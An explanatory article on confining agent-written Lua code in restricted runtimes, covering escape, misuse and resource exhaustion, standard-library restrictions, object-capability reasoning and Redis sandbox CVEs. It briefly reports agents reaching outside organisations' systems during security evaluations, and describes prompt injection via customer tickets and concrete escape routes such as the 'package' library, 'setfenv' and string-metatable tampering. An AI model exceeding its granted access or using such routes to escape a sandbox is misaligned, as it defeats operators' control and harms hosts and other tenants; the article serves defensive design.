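# Language-level sandboxing of untrusted agent code: restricted Lua runtimes and escape to the host

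## Why agents run generated code, and what that code must be kept from

An AI agent is a language model working in a loop. It reads a task, requests an action from a tool such as a database search, reads the result, and continues until it has an answer. Some agents avoid most of this back-and-forth by writing a short program that uses the tools directly. The application then has to run a program that nobody has reviewed. One way to do this is language-level sandboxing, in which the interpreter (the software that executes the program) gives the program access only to what the application provides. Developers often choose Lua, a small scripting language long used in games and web servers.

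Orchestration code is a program, written by a model or a user, that decides which tools an agent calls and in what order. The worry with any sandbox for this code is that the code will escape the interpreter into the host, which is the application that embeds the interpreter and the machine that application runs on.

### One script instead of two hundred requests

Suppose a support manager asks an agent which business customers have waited more than two weeks for a refund. The agent could answer with ten lines of Lua:

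```lua
local tickets = search_tickets("refund", 200)
local overdue = {}
for _, ticket in ipairs(tickets) do
  local account = get_account(ticket.account_id)
  if ticket.days_open > 14 and account.plan == "business" then
    table.insert(overdue, ticket.id .. ": " .. account.owner)
  end
end
send_report("support-leads", table.concat(overdue, "\n"))
return #overdue
```

`search_tickets`, `get_account` and `send_report` are host functions. They belong to the host application and run with its privileges, and the script may call them. The rest of the script is ordinary Lua. If the search returns 200 tickets, the script makes 202 calls to host functions (one search, 200 account lookups and one report), and the model gets back a single number.

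With conventional tool calling, the model emits a structured request for each call, usually in JSON. The application runs the call and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model reads before generating more. This takes time and uses tokens, the word fragments by which providers bill. Anthropic's documentation page *Programmatic tool calling* gives the example of checking the expenses of 20 employees. Direct calls take 20 round trips through the model and add thousands of expense lines to the context, while a single script does all 20 lookups and returns only the people who overspent.

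Copying data between tools also uses tokens. *Code execution with MCP*, an Anthropic article about agents that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (an open standard for such connections), describes moving a meeting transcript from Google Drive to a Salesforce record. The whole text passes through the model twice, which could add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting. The article also describes a larger saving, from 150,000 tokens to 2,000, which comes from loading only the tool descriptions the agent needs instead of all of them at the start.

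Savings on ordinary work are smaller. On a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, Anthropic measured about 38% fewer billed input tokens and no change in accuracy. On τ²-bench, a set of customer-service conversations where each turn needs only one or two calls, scores stayed the same and the cost rose by about 8%. A script must still return to the model when the next step depends on how the model interprets the last result.

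*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared code with JSON tool calls across 14 models on 309 function-calling problems, and 11 of the models did at least as well with code. The other three often wrote a literal escape sequence where a line break belonged, so their longer programs failed with syntax errors. The advantage of code grew with the number of calls, reaching 18.8 percentage points in chains of 12 or more. When a task needed many calls at once, Claude Sonnet 5 began to drop JSON requests at between 70 and 72 calls, well short of the 200 lookups above, while its scripts still made every call at 100. The test measured how well models write code more than how well they handle data, because its functions were stand-ins that returned their own arguments and contacted no real service.

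*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder comparison, in which two models did simulated office work through several kinds of interface. With one interface, the model wrote programs that called tools from a fixed catalogue, as in a restricted Lua runtime, though these programs were in Python. Another was a plain shell, a command line through which an agent can run any program. The table gives the average score, with credit for partial success, and the tokens used per task.

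| Benchmark and model | One tool call at a time | Program over fixed tools | Plain shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, Opus-4.8 | 44.9%, 945k | 52.9%, 406k | 69.4%, 264k |
| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | 45.3%, 465k | 45.1%, 242k | 67.1%, 377k |
| APEX-Agents, Opus-4.8 | 41.1%, 397k | 40.1%, 337k | 48.5%, 215k |
| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 | 39.8%, 328k | 37.8%, 256k | 44.6%, 176k |

Programs that call fixed tools saved tokens in every row but raised the score in only one, and the shell scored higher than they did in every row. Mak and colleagues therefore recommend the shell wherever an operator can isolate arbitrary code execution, and the fixed catalogue where security or compliance rules require one. So performance alone is a weak reason to choose a restricted runtime over a well-isolated shell, and the case for one has to rest mostly on security.

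### Why the host cannot trust the script

The dullest reason is that models make mistakes. In the office tasks of Mak and colleagues, only 65% of program runs on TheAgentCompany reported success, against 93% of individual tool calls. Most failed programs do no harm, but a loop with the wrong exit condition can freeze the application around it. NVIDIA's *Code Agent Sample*, a small dungeon game in which a model writes Lua to steer the player's companion, comes with a threat model that covers accidents and attacks alike. It lists six dangers:

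- calls to functions that reach files, the network or the operating system
- unlimited use of memory
- runaway recursion, where a function keeps calling itself
- endless loops
- tampering with metatables, the Lua tables that define how other values behave
- corruption of the game's own data

The next cause is prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in content that the agent reads and the model follows them. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* describes a code repository whose README file contains unusual instructions, which the agent may then act on in ways its operator didn't expect. In the refund example, customers write the tickets, so any customer can put text in front of the agent. The script offers some protection, because the tickets pass through Lua and the model sees only a count. But if the agent first opens a few tickets, perhaps to learn what fields they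 have, it also reads what the customers wrote, and the program it then writes may carry out a customer's hidden instructions.

Anthropic warns that tool results are strings that can contain anything, including code, and that a program that executes such a string is open to injection even if the model behaved perfectly.

Sometimes a stranger writes the program. *Tactus*, an alpha-stage, Lua-based language for agent workflows, is meant for platforms that run their users' agent definitions, much as the automation services n8n and Zapier run their users' workflows. One customer's workflow must not reach another customer's data. This case is harder than model error because the author may have studied the sandbox and can try to escape it as often as the platform allows.

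Finally, a model may pursue an aim that nobody gave it. OpenAI disclosed in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that its agents had reached systems belonging to outside organisations during security evaluations. Anthropic disclosed the same about its own agents, according to Anadolu Agency (July 2026).

The host usually cannot tell which of these causes lies behind a given script. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to secure agent design, therefore recommends assuming that hostile input may have compromised the model and having the surrounding software enforce the limits. A system prompt that tells the model never to obey malicious instructions depends on the model, which may itself be compromised.

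### Escape, misuse and resource exhaustion

At least three different things can go wrong with a sandbox, though people tend to treat its safety as a single property. The refund script can illustrate all three.

An **escape** happens when sandboxed code gains an ability on the host that the host did not grant. None of the three functions in the script opens files, so a version of the script that read the host's stored passwords would have escaped.

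**Misuse** is harm done with abilities that the host granted. If the code replaces `"support-leads"` with an outsider's address and drops the filter, `send_report` posts the names of 200 account holders to a stranger, even though the interpreter and the function both work as intended. *Sandboxing Layers*, a chapter of the Tactus project's guide, acknowledges that an agent with a filesystem tool and a network tool can still do damage through them. *Sandlock* (2026), a paper on confining agent code under Linux, explains that tighter confinement of a single process does not help much, because a legitimate step often needs the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a channel to the outside.

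**Resource exhaustion** means that a script uses so much time or memory that the host slows down or crashes. The script needs no forbidden abilities to do this, and a careless loop can cause it as easily as an attack. According to the documentation of *Lua* (also called Lua.ex), a Lua interpreter for the Elixir programming language, its sandbox controls which functions a script may call, which does not stop a script from looping forever.

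NVIDIA's six dangers fit these headings fairly well. Access to system functions and tampering with metatables are routes to escape, while excessive memory use, recursion and endless loops are forms of exhaustion. Corruption of the game's data is harder to classify. If a script sets the player's health to an absurd value, that is misuse if the host's developers meant the field to be writable, and closer to an escape if they didn't.

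Different harms from generated code need different defenses. Removing Lua's file functions does not stop an endless loop, and a time limit does not stop the code from sending a report to the wrong person. Code can also leak a customer list without escaping the sandbox.

### What lies between the script and the hardware

Several layers of software separate a script from the physical machine. In the diagram, each dashed line marks a boundary that a particular kind of sandbox enforces.

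```text
script (Lua from a model or a user)
- - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - -  language-level sandbox
interpreter
host process (application, host functions)
- - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - -  OS sandbox, container, gVisor
kernel
- - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - -  virtual machine
hypervisor
hardware
```

The interpreter enforces the top boundary. It normally runs inside the host process, so the script's data sits in the same memory as the application's. This keeps the sandbox's overhead low, but it also means that a script that exploits a flaw to escape the interpreter can do whatever the application can do.

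The host process runs on top of the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls access to files, memory and the network. Operating-system sandboxes and containers use the kernel to restrict whole processes, including the interpreter. A container is a group of processes that has a restricted view of the system but shares the host's kernel. Anthropic points out that code in a standard container still makes its requests directly to that kernel, so a vulnerability there could let the code escape. gVisor, a stricter alternative, intercepts those requests and handles most of them itself, so malicious code would have to defeat gVisor before it could attack the host's kernel.

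A virtual machine has its own kernel, which sits above the lowest boundary. The hypervisor, which divides a physical computer into virtual ones, enforces that boundary with help from the processor, so a flaw in the virtual machine's kernel does not directly compromise the host. A microVM is a small virtual machine. Anthropic cautions that virtual machines are not automatically safer than gVisor, because much depends on the quality of the hypervisor and of the software that imitates hardware devices.

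The boundaries in the diagram protect different things, so their order is not a ranking with the strongest at the bottom. Suppose an application runs its Lua interpreter and keeps its customer database password in the same container. A script that escapes the interpreter can take the password without escaping the container. The container still protects the machine and the other programs on it, but not a secret stored in the container with the script. None of the boundaries stops a script from misusing `send_report`, because the host built that function to send data out.

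### Tactus and other systems that run agent-written Lua

Several current projects use Lua for code that agents write. *Legion*, from the software agency Software Mansion, runs agents inside Elixir applications and has them write Lua by default, on the grounds that Lua is much easier to sandbox securely. *Puck*, a library of building blocks for Elixir agents, runs model-written Lua that can call functions the developer supplies. *Lua*, the interpreter that Legion uses, lists AI agents restricted to developer-exposed functions as a primary use case. NVIDIA runs the Lua function behind its dungeon companion every game tick until the task is complete, so one request to the model can cover dozens of moves.

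Tactus is the most useful running example because its developers argue so boldly for Lua on security grounds. A Tactus workflow mixes ordinary code with "agent turns", points where a model decides what to do. The runtime saves its state at each agent turn, tool call and human decision, so a workflow can wait days for someone to approve a deployment and then resume where it stopped. The developers also want agents to write and revise workflows themselves, which makes the code harder to trust. They label the software alpha and "not production-ready".

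The *Tactus* package page says that Python "can't be safely sandboxed" and that Lua "was designed for it", citing Lua's decades of use in game modding, nginx plugins and Redis scripts. By default, according to the page, a workflow has no access to files, the network or environment variables, and its only capabilities are the tools that the operator provides.

NVIDIA compared Python with Lua and ChaiScript, another embeddable language, and reached the same verdict: models are better at writing Python, but NVIDIA did not think it could be confined safely. NVIDIA says Lua was designed for embedding from the start, though a long record of embedding is only partial evidence that a language can contain a hostile program. Mak and colleagues did run their programs in a restricted Python runtime, but they were studying quality and cost rather than attacks.

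The Tactus developers do not rely on Lua alone either. Their command `tactus run` starts each workflow in a Docker container and stops with an error if Docker is missing, unless the operator has explicitly turned the container off. The developers justify this extra layer by the damage an agent can do with powerful tools, such as those that write files or run Python. They pair it with a broker, a trusted process outside the container that holds the credentials. A bug in the interpreter would be another good reason for the container, and it bears more directly on the claim about Lua.

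## How Lua code is denied access to files, processes and the network

Lua has a reputation for being easy to sandbox because it can do little on its own. It has arithmetic, strings, tables, functions and loops, but no statement that opens a file, starts a program or contacts a server. A script can do these things only through functions that the host installs, most of them written in C. The *Lua 5.4 Reference Manual*, by Lua's creators Ierusalimschy, de Figueiredo and Celes (2020), describes the language as a library with no main program of its own. A host calls the library to run a piece of code, and can register C functions for that code to call.

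Lua code gets the standard library the same way. The `lua` command-line program installs all of it, as does any C application that calls `luaL_openlibs`, the usual one-line setup. An application can instead install only some of the libraries, or install them all for its own use and hide most of the standard library from untrusted scripts. Both approaches require someone to choose which functions untrusted code can use.

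### What the standard library exposes

Public documentation for three sandboxes describes how they restrict Lua code. Luau is a dialect of Lua from the game platform Roblox, and according to its documentation, its developers assume that some of the code it runs is actively malicious. LuaSandbox is a PHP extension that MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, can use to run its editors' Lua modules. PHP's *Differences from Standard Lua* lists what it removes. Lua.ex is the Lua interpreter for Elixir that Legion uses, and HexDocs' *Security and sandboxing* describes its defaults.

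| Library or function | What it exposes | Luau | LuaSandbox | Lua.ex default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `io` | files, and running other programs | removed | removed | blocked |
| `os` | running programs, environment variables, deleting files, ending the process | keeps `clock`, `date`, `difftime`, `time` | keeps the same four | blocks `execute`, `exit`, `getenv`, `remove`, `rename`, `tmpname` |
| `package` | files, and loading compiled native code | removed | removed | blocked |
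| `dofile`, `loadfile` | running code from a file | removed | removed | blocked |
| `load`, `loadstring` | compiling new code during the run | `loadstring` takes source text only | removed | blocked |
| `debug` | the interpreter's internals | keeps `traceback` and `info` | keeps `traceback` | available |
| `string.dump` | a function's bytecode | removed | removed | not on the block list |
| `collectgarbage` | memory management for the whole interpreter | reports memory use only | unavailable | not on the block list |

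The `io` and `os` libraries are obvious risks. The `package` library is easier to overlook because its name suggests housekeeping, but it can load compiled native code, which is not subject to Lua's rules.

The ordinary `load` function can also expose the host's globals to a script. `load` compiles Lua code and, unless the caller supplies another environment, gives that code the interpreter's global environment, the table where the standard libraries live. The script can therefore reach the host's globals even if the host gave it a restricted environment. LuaSandbox's developers say they removed `load` for a different reason, to be able to analyse a script's code before it runs. Both `load` and `loadstring` can also accept bytecode, and crafted bytecode can corrupt the interpreter's memory.

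The `debug` library lets a script bypass rules that ordinary code must follow. A script can normally replace the metatable of a table, but according to the manual it can replace that of a string or number only through `debug`. In standard Lua, `debug` can also return the registry, an internal table where the interpreter keeps the global environment. Some `debug` functions are also not memory-safe, according to Luau's developers.

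Most of the `string` library only processes text, except `string.dump`, which turns a function into bytecode. `string.rep`, which repeats a string, can exhaust memory but doesn't give a script access to files, processes or the network. `collectgarbage` doesn't open files either, but Luau's developers restricted it because a script that changes how the interpreter reclaims memory can disrupt other code in the same process.

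LuaSandbox also closes some small leaks that are easy to miss. Its `tostring` omits memory addresses because they would help an attacker exploit a memory error. Its random-number functions keep their own state, so a script cannot reseed the generator behind PHP's `rand()`. It has no `print`, because `print` writes to the host process's standard output.

### An environment for three tools

A host can keep `os` for itself and still deny it to a script, because Lua looks up global names in an ordinary table that whoever loads the code chooses. This table is called the environment, and each chunk (the unit of code that Lua compiles at one time) has a hidden variable, `_ENV`, that holds it. When a script uses a name that it has not declared as a local variable, such as `os`, the compiler translates the name to `_ENV.os`.

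The refund script from the previous section uses three tools and three standard functions. In Lua 5.2 or later, a host could run it like this:

```lua
local env = {
  ipairs = ipairs,
  table = { insert = table.insert, concat = table.concat },
  search_tickets = search_tickets,
  get_account = get_account,
  send_report = send_report,
}
local script = assert(load(source, "refund script", "t", env))
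local ok, result = pcall(script)
```

`source` is the text the model wrote. The second argument to `load` is a label for error messages, `"t"` makes `load` accept source text and reject bytecode, and the last argument becomes the script's `_ENV`. `pcall` runs the script and catches any errors.

Suppose a customer hides instructions in a ticket, and the model follows them by adding a call to `os.execute`, which runs a shell command.

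1. The compiler finds no local variable called `os`, so it translates the call to `_ENV.os.execute`.
2. When the script runs, Lua looks for `"os"` in `env`. The table has no such field, and no metatable that redirects the lookup, so the result is `nil`.
3. Lua tries to read the field `execute` from `nil` and raises an error.
4. `pcall` returns `false` and a message saying that the script tried to index a nil value.

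The host's `os` table is still in the same memory, but no name in the script refers to it. Any tool calls the script made before that line are not undone, including any report it has already sent.

Other sandboxes do the same thing but give clearer error messages. In *sandbox.lua*, a small library on GitHub, the error is "os.execute not found". Lua.ex keeps the function's name but replaces the function with one that raises an error when called. An agent's developer may prefer these sandboxes because the model often has to read the error and rewrite its program.

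#### The older mechanism in Lua 5.1

Many hosts, including Redis, LuaSandbox and LuaJIT (a fast Lua compiler), still use Lua 5.1 or something close to it. Lua 5.1 has no `_ENV`. Instead, each function has a reference to its environment table, which `setfenv` replaces. The host compiles the script, calls `setfenv(script, env)`, and runs it. The call to `os.execute` then fails as it does above.

The difference matters if the script has access to `setfenv`. *The evolution of Lua, continued* (Ierusalimschy, de Figueiredo and Celes, 2025), a history of the language's later versions, calls `setfenv` and its companion `getfenv` "at once too powerful and not powerful enough". With `setfenv`, any code that can call a function can also change that function's environment. If the host's developers wrote `get_account` in Lua, and it passes a database password to a helper function that it looks up by a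 global name, a script with `setfenv` could substitute its own helper and receive the password.

Lua 5.2 removed both functions in 2011. Since then, outside code can change a function's environment only if the function makes that possible or if that code has the `debug` library.

#### A recipe that protects the wrong thing

In the same history, Ierusalimschy and colleagues give two recipes for running code that is "probably untrusted". One is to fill a new table with trusted functions, as above. The other is to use an empty table that falls back to the existing globals whenever a field is missing:

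```lua
_ENV = setmetatable({}, {__index = _ENV})
```

Lua looks up any name missing from the new table in the table that the metatable's `__index` field points to. A script in this environment cannot overwrite the host's global variables, because its assignments land in the new table. It can still read all of them, including `io` and `os` if the host installed them. It can also modify shared tables such as `string` and `table`, because it can fetch them and write to their fields. This recipe contains clumsy code well enough, but hostile code can reach everything the host's globals expose. It is safe only if the table behind `__index` is safe.

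### Everything the script can reach

Leaving `os` out of the environment shows only that the script cannot find `os` under that name. To show that the script cannot reach it at all, the host's developer has to consider every value the script could obtain. The developer starts with a set R₀, which contains everything in the script's environment and the strings, numbers, tables and functions the script can create for itself, then expands it step by step to include the other values the script could obtain.

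```text
R(n+1) = R(n)
       + every field the script can read from a table in R(n)
       + everything a function in R(n) can return, or pass to
         a function that the script supplies
       + everything Lua reaches through the metatable of a value in R(n)
```

Once a step adds nothing new, the set is complete. The host is safe only if no value in it carries authority that the host did not mean to grant. (This assumes that the interpreter itself works correctly. A memory error can give a script values that no sequence of legitimate steps would reach.)

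The refund script's environment supplies `ipairs`, a table of two functions, and the three tools. The script can get `insert` and `concat` by reading the table's fields, and an iterator function by calling `ipairs`.

A script can call string functions even if `env` has no field called `string`. The `string` library gives all strings a common metatable, which lets a script write `name:upper()` to get a string in capitals. The script can also reach `string.rep` and `string.dump` through any string, so leaving `string` out of `env` doesn't withhold them. But nothing in the library opens a file, and `string.dump` is of little use without a function that loads bytecode.

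The set also contains whatever the three tools return. If `get_account` returns a table of plain text and numbers, that adds no authority, but if it returns a live database connection, the set includes that connection too.

#### Where the argument comes from

This way of reasoning comes from research on object capabilities. A capability is a reference that a program must hold to use a resource, and holding it is enough. In an object-capability language, a program can affect the outside world only through references it holds, so what it may do depends on what it can reach.

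Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, a doctoral dissertation, sets out four ways for one object to come to hold a reference to another:

- It held the reference from the start.
- It created the other object.
- Its own creator already held the reference and gave it to the new object at birth.
- A third object that could reach both of them passed the reference along.

Miller sums these up as "only connectivity begets connectivity". No object can acquire access out of nothing, so two groups of objects with no link between them can never become connected.

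The rules hold only if the language also stops a program from forging references, as C++ allows by turning an integer into a pointer, and from reading another object's private state. There must be no changeable state that every object shares regardless of its references. Lua does well on the first two conditions, because scripts cannot create or modify the `userdata` values that represent host objects, and cannot read a function's local variables from outside it without the `debug` library. Lua is weaker on shared state, because every script in an interpreter uses the same string metatable.

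Miller also describes loader isolation, which a safe version of `load` needs. A loader takes code and a list of references, and the new object gets only those references. The caller can then run code whose behavior is unknown, and withhold a permission "merely by not providing it". Many languages break this rule with what Miller calls magic names, which are names in the code that lead to authority the caller did not supply. Java breaks it because some system classes that carry authority stay available regardless of what the caller specifies.

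Lua's `load`, when given an explicit environment, comes close to Miller's loader. The string library is an exception, because a script can reach it through any string without going through its environment. Miller's language, E, also has a few magic names, which he calls "mostly harmless" because they provide no authority. The string library is harmless in the same way if no script can change it.

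#### How far to trace

A reviewer searching for what the script can reach must also decide whether to look inside functions. `send_report` presumably holds a connection to a mail server in a private variable. The script can't read that variable, but it can send mail through the server by calling the function. A cautious reviewer could therefore count everything inside a reachable function as reachable. Miller calls this a topology-only bound, because it follows the references and ignores what the code does with them. It never underestimates what a script can do, but it often overestimates, because a function may exist to limit access to what it holds. Miller advises using this bound for code one does not rely on, and reasoning about behaviour only for code one has grounds to trust.

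People make mistakes when they reason about how permitted functions behave. In *Object Capabilities and Isolation of Untrusted Web Applications*, Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly examined ADsafe, a Yahoo! system that let web pages carry JavaScript advertisements without giving them control of the page. ADsafe barred advertisements from naming the page's global object, through which code can reach everything else on the page. But one of ADsafe's library functions returned that object when an advertisement called it in a way the developers had not anticipated. A review that checked only the list of permitted functions would have missed this flaw, which the developers promptly fixed.

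### Allow-lists and deny-lists

The environment built above is an allow-list. It starts empty, and the script gets only what the host adds. A deny-list starts with the whole library and removes the dangerous parts. The two could produce the same sandbox if nobody made a mistake.

Leaving a function off an allow-list by mistake makes scripts that need it fail, and their authors complain. Forgetting to put one on a deny-list breaks nothing, so an attacker may be the first to notice. LuaSandbox's developers follow the stricter allow-list policy. They withhold `collectgarbage`, `gcinfo` and the whole coroutine library, which lets scripts pause and resume functions, only because nobody has reviewed them for security.

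Lua.ex instead uses a deny-list, so anything missing from the list stays callable, including the `debug` library. How much that matters depends on which `debug` functions Lua.ex implements, but Luau and LuaSandbox both remove nearly all of that library as a precaution.

Lua.ex's `sandboxed` option replaces the default blocklist instead of extending it. A developer who passes `sandboxed: [[:string, :rep]]`, perhaps to stop scripts from making huge strings, therefore blocks `string.rep` but unblocks `os.execute`. The Lua.ex guide states this under the heading "Adding to the sandbox". To keep the default list and block more functions, the developer can call `Lua.sandbox/2` for each one.

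Luau is harder to classify because its developers removed what they considered unsafe from the standard library, as in a deny-list, but did so in the language itself. An application that embeds Luau gets the reduced library without configuring anything. Luanti is a game engine whose players install each other's modifications. Its documentation, *Lua Environment*, describes a secure and an insecure environment, with functions such as `os.execute` and `package.loadlib` available only in the insecure one.

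#### The library that Debian left behind

Redis is an in-memory database that runs Lua scripts sent by its users. In February 2022 it became the best-known case of an incomplete deny-list, because of a fault in Debian's packaging rather than in Redis's own code.

Redis's developers build a copy of Lua into the program. Wiz's *CVE-2022-0543* explains that Debian, a Linux distribution, supplies Lua as a separate shared library, so its packagers had to write their own setup code. That code installed the `package` library, which the original Redis never installs. According to the write-up *An unexpected Redis sandbox escape affecting only Debian, Ubuntu, and other derivatives*, installing it created the global variables `module`, `require` and `package`. The setup code then cleared `module` and `require` but left `package`.

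As the table above shows, `package` can load native code. A user who could send scripts to the database could therefore run programs on the server. Ubuntu's *CVE-2022-0543* (2022) credits Reginaldo Silva with discovering the flaw and gives it a severity score of 10.0, the maximum. The vulnerability database GCVE (2022) lists it as confirmed to be exploited in real attacks by 28 March, less than six weeks after publication. The fix added `package=nil` to the end of the setup code.

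The packagers had evidently understood the danger, because they removed `require`, the function normally used to load a library. But they considered the names a script might use rather than everything it could reach. An allow-list would have kept the third variable out of the script's environment even if nobody had remembered it.

An allow-list can fail when someone approves a function that exposes more than it seems to. Redis uses an allow-list for global names, and until 2025 it included `setfenv`, `getfenv` and `newproxy`.

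### Keeping scripts apart in one interpreter

A host that runs many scripts often runs them all in one interpreter to save time and memory. Even if each script has its own environment table and none can reach `io` or `os`, the scripts can still affect one another through anything they share.

One script usually interferes with another through the string metatable. If one customer's script changes what `upper` does to strings, any other customer's script that later calls `name:upper()` runs the first customer's code and passes it the name. If the second script has more privileges, the first customer's code runs in the middle of a more privileged task. Library tables carry the same risk, so the environment above has a fresh `table` with two functions instead of the host's own `table` library.

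Maffeis and colleagues found this problem at Facebook, which let outside developers add JavaScript applications to its pages. Facebook blocked the applications from reaching the page's global object, but they all shared the same built-in functions, and JavaScript functions can carry properties. One application could attach a message to a built-in function for another to read. Maffeis and colleagues also showed that an application could escape the sandbox by replacing a built-in function that Facebook's own code relied on. Lua functions have no properties, but a shared table that scripts can write to would allow the same attacks.

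The same paper contains a proof of what isolation requires. Call the *authority* of a program an upper limit on all the reads and writes it could perform. Let H be the contents of memory at the start, and let t₁, t₂ and so on be the programs, in the order in which they run. The programs are isolated if two conditions hold:

```text
for i < j:     no location that t(i) has authority to write, given H,
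               is one that t(j) has authority to read
for every i:   t(i) has no authority, given H, over anything forbidden
```

The theorem applies only to languages in which programs cannot create new authority, much as in Miller's rules. Maffeis and colleagues proved this property for two restricted versions of JavaScript. In one of them, they had to make the properties of built-in objects read-only so that programs could not communicate through them. The theorem does not guarantee anything about Lua, and Luau's developers say they have not formally proved their own sandbox. But it shows why a separate environment for each script is not enough. If two scripts can both read and write the same string metatable, the first condition fails.

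#### Luau's read-only tables

At startup, a Luau host marks the tables that scripts share (the library tables, the string metatable and the global table) as read-only. Scripts cannot undo this, and it blocks all writes, including those made with `rawset`, which normally bypasses metatables.

If all scripts used the locked global table directly, none could create a global variable. Roblox therefore gives each script its own empty global table, with an `__index` field that points to the locked one. Scripts write to their own table and read the libraries from the locked one. This is the second recipe from Ierusalimschy and colleagues, and it is safe here because the locked table holds nothing dangerous and nobody can change it.

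One gap remains in Luau's sandbox. The functions `getfenv` and `setfenv` let a script insert global variables into other scripts that are currently calling it. Luau's developers acknowledge the problem and would like to disable both functions, but too many Roblox games depend on them. The developers suggest limiting contact between trusted and untrusted code, or running the two in separate interpreters.

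#### The metatables that Redis did not lock

Redis also locked its shared tables by making every table reachable from the global table read-only at startup. However, the string metatable is attached to the strings themselves, not stored in a field of the global table, so Redis missed it and scripts could change it.

According to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-46818 Detail*, the flaw let a logged-in user run code "in the context of another user". This counts as an escape because the script gained the other user's database privileges, which the host had never granted it, although the flaw did not by itself let the script open a file or start a program on the server. It affected every version of Redis with Lua scripting through 8.2.1. OSV's *CVE-2025-46818* (2025) rates its severity as medium, with a score of 6.0, well below that of the Debian flaw. Administrators who could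 not upgrade to version 8.2.2 had to stop users from running any scripts.

The patch *Lua script can be executed in the context of another user (CVE-2025-46818)* (Tezcan, 2025) locks the metatables of strings, numbers, booleans, functions and the other basic types. It also removes `setfenv`, `getfenv` and `newproxy` from the allow-list, although an administrator can restore them with a hidden setting. `newproxy` creates an object with its own metatable, and a script can give that object a finalizer, which is code that runs when the interpreter reclaims the object's memory. Luau's developers dropped finalizers partly because they run in the middle of whatever the interpreter is doing, which may be running someone else's script.

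Lua has a long record of running untrusted code, and the developers of Tactus cite Redis as part of it. But the 2025 flaw had been in Redis for as long as Redis had run Lua. Redis's developers had an allow-list, read-only tables and years of scrutiny, yet they missed that any string provides a path to shared state.

#### A separate interpreter for each customer

A host can avoid most of this by giving untrusted code its own interpreter state. Since version 4, Lua has supported multiple independent states in one process, each with its own global table and string metatable. Luau's developers recommend separate states for trusted and untrusted code when the host needs guaranteed isolation, and describe their read-only tables as the lower-overhead alternative.

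For a platform that runs many customers' workflows, giving each run a fresh Lua state is probably worth the extra overhead. A script that alters the string metatable then affects only its own run. The host's own functions still need care, because scripts in different states can affect each other through a tool that both call. The states also share the host process's memory, so a memory error in the interpreter can expose every customer's data.

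## Functions and objects the host passes to the script

The refund script needs its host functions to do anything useful, but the restrictions on the script do not apply inside those functions. `get_account` can connect to a database, read files or start programs, and the operating system treats a query the script triggers like any other query from the application.

Puck calls its host functions callbacks. After a list of blocked libraries, its documentation states, "The only risk is user-provided callbacks." Flaws in the interpreter are also a risk, but application developers are most likely to make mistakes in the callbacks, because they have to write those themselves, while Puck supplies the blocklist.

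Some tools run in another process. According to Tactus' *Sandboxing and Security*, an operator can have Tactus start a tool server as a separate program with its own credentials. A script that calls such a tool uses that program's privileges, which may be narrower or wider than those of the process that runs Lua.

### One call across the bridge

The bridge is the layer that passes values and calls between the interpreter and the host. Suppose the host is a Python application that embeds Lua through a library called Lupa. Its version of `get_account` might look like this:

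```python
def get_account(account_id):
    if not isinstance(account_id, str) or len(account_id) > 20:
        raise ValueError("account_id must be a string of up to 20 characters")
    account = database.find_account(account_id, tenant=current_tenant)
    if account is None:
        raise LookupError("no such account")
    return lua.table_from({"plan": account.plan, "owner": account.owner})
```

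When the script reaches the line `local account = get_account(ticket.account_id)`, the call goes through these steps:

1. Lua finds `get_account` in the script's environment. The value is a reference to a Python function, so the call goes to the bridge.
2. The bridge converts the argument. According to PyPI's *Lupa*, the library's documentation, Lupa decodes Lua strings as UTF-8 unless the host chooses another encoding.
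3. The function checks what it received. Lua has no parameter types, so a script can pass a number, a table or nothing at all.
4. The function queries the database with the application's own login. The host set `current_tenant`, the platform customer for whom the script runs, before the script started. If the tenant were an argument, a script could name somebody else's.
5. The function picks two fields and builds a Lua table from them. The rest of the account record stays in Python.
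6. If a check or the query fails, Python raises an exception and the bridge turns it into a Lua error, which the script can catch with `pcall`.

Errors can also expose host data to the script. A database library may put a server address or the text of a query in its exceptions, and the script can read the message and send it on. The host can prevent this by logging the details and giving the script a short message. In the example, a missing account and another tenant's account produce the same message, so a script cannot use errors to find out which account numbers exist. A bridge that passes the exception object instead of its text is more dangerous, because the script may be able to reach other parts of the host through that object.

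The host still needs to check arguments when the model has received a description of each function. Puck, for example, can generate a schema that describes which callbacks exist and how to write valid Lua for them. The schema covers the message that contains the program, but the program can still call `search_products` with any value.

Conversion can also change what a value means. Moon's *Lua Sandbox Audit* lists the conversions in Moon, a server with Redis-style Lua scripting. Lua's `true` and `false` become the integers 1 and 0 on the server, and integers become Lua numbers when they return to the script. A `false` that makes the round trip therefore comes back as the number 0, which Lua treats as true in a condition. If that `false` meant that a manager had not approved a refund, the script would then treat the refund as approved.

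### Copies, handles and live objects

A host can give a script data in three ways.

| What the script gets | What it can do with it | What the host must get right |
|---|---|---|
| A copy made of plain values | read the copy and change it | which fields go into the copy |
| An opaque handle | keep it, or pass it to a host function | which functions accept it, and what they do with it |
| A live host object | read and set its fields, and call its methods | everything the object leads to |

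A copy is the easiest to review. If the script sets `account.plan = "business"` on its copy, the host's record stays the same. Copies are also easy to save, unlike an open database connection, which helps when a Tactus workflow has to pause and resume. However, copying large data takes time and memory, and a copy goes out of date if the record changes during the run.

A script may still be able to change the host's data after the host copies it into a Lua table. Lupa's `table_from` copies only the outermost level unless the host sets `recursive=True`, an option added in version 2.1. Without it, if an account contains a list of contacts, the new table's `contacts` field still refers to the original Python list, so the script can change that list in the host's memory.

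Handles are useful for things that a host cannot copy, such as an open file or a database transaction. In *Lua*, the Elixir interpreter, a host can wrap any Elixir value as `{:userdata, term}`. The script can store the handle and pass it back, but cannot inspect the value it holds.

A script can guess an account number but has to get a handle from the host, so a handle can serve as a capability. A function that accepts handles still has to check their type, since a script may pass a database handle instead of a file handle.

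The host must also be careful with handles that scripts return. In an example from *Lua*'s documentation, a script returns a handle as its final result, and the host receives the original value, including its `secret` field, which the script never received. An agent application that prints every result into the model's context would include the secret, and the model might repeat it in the next script.

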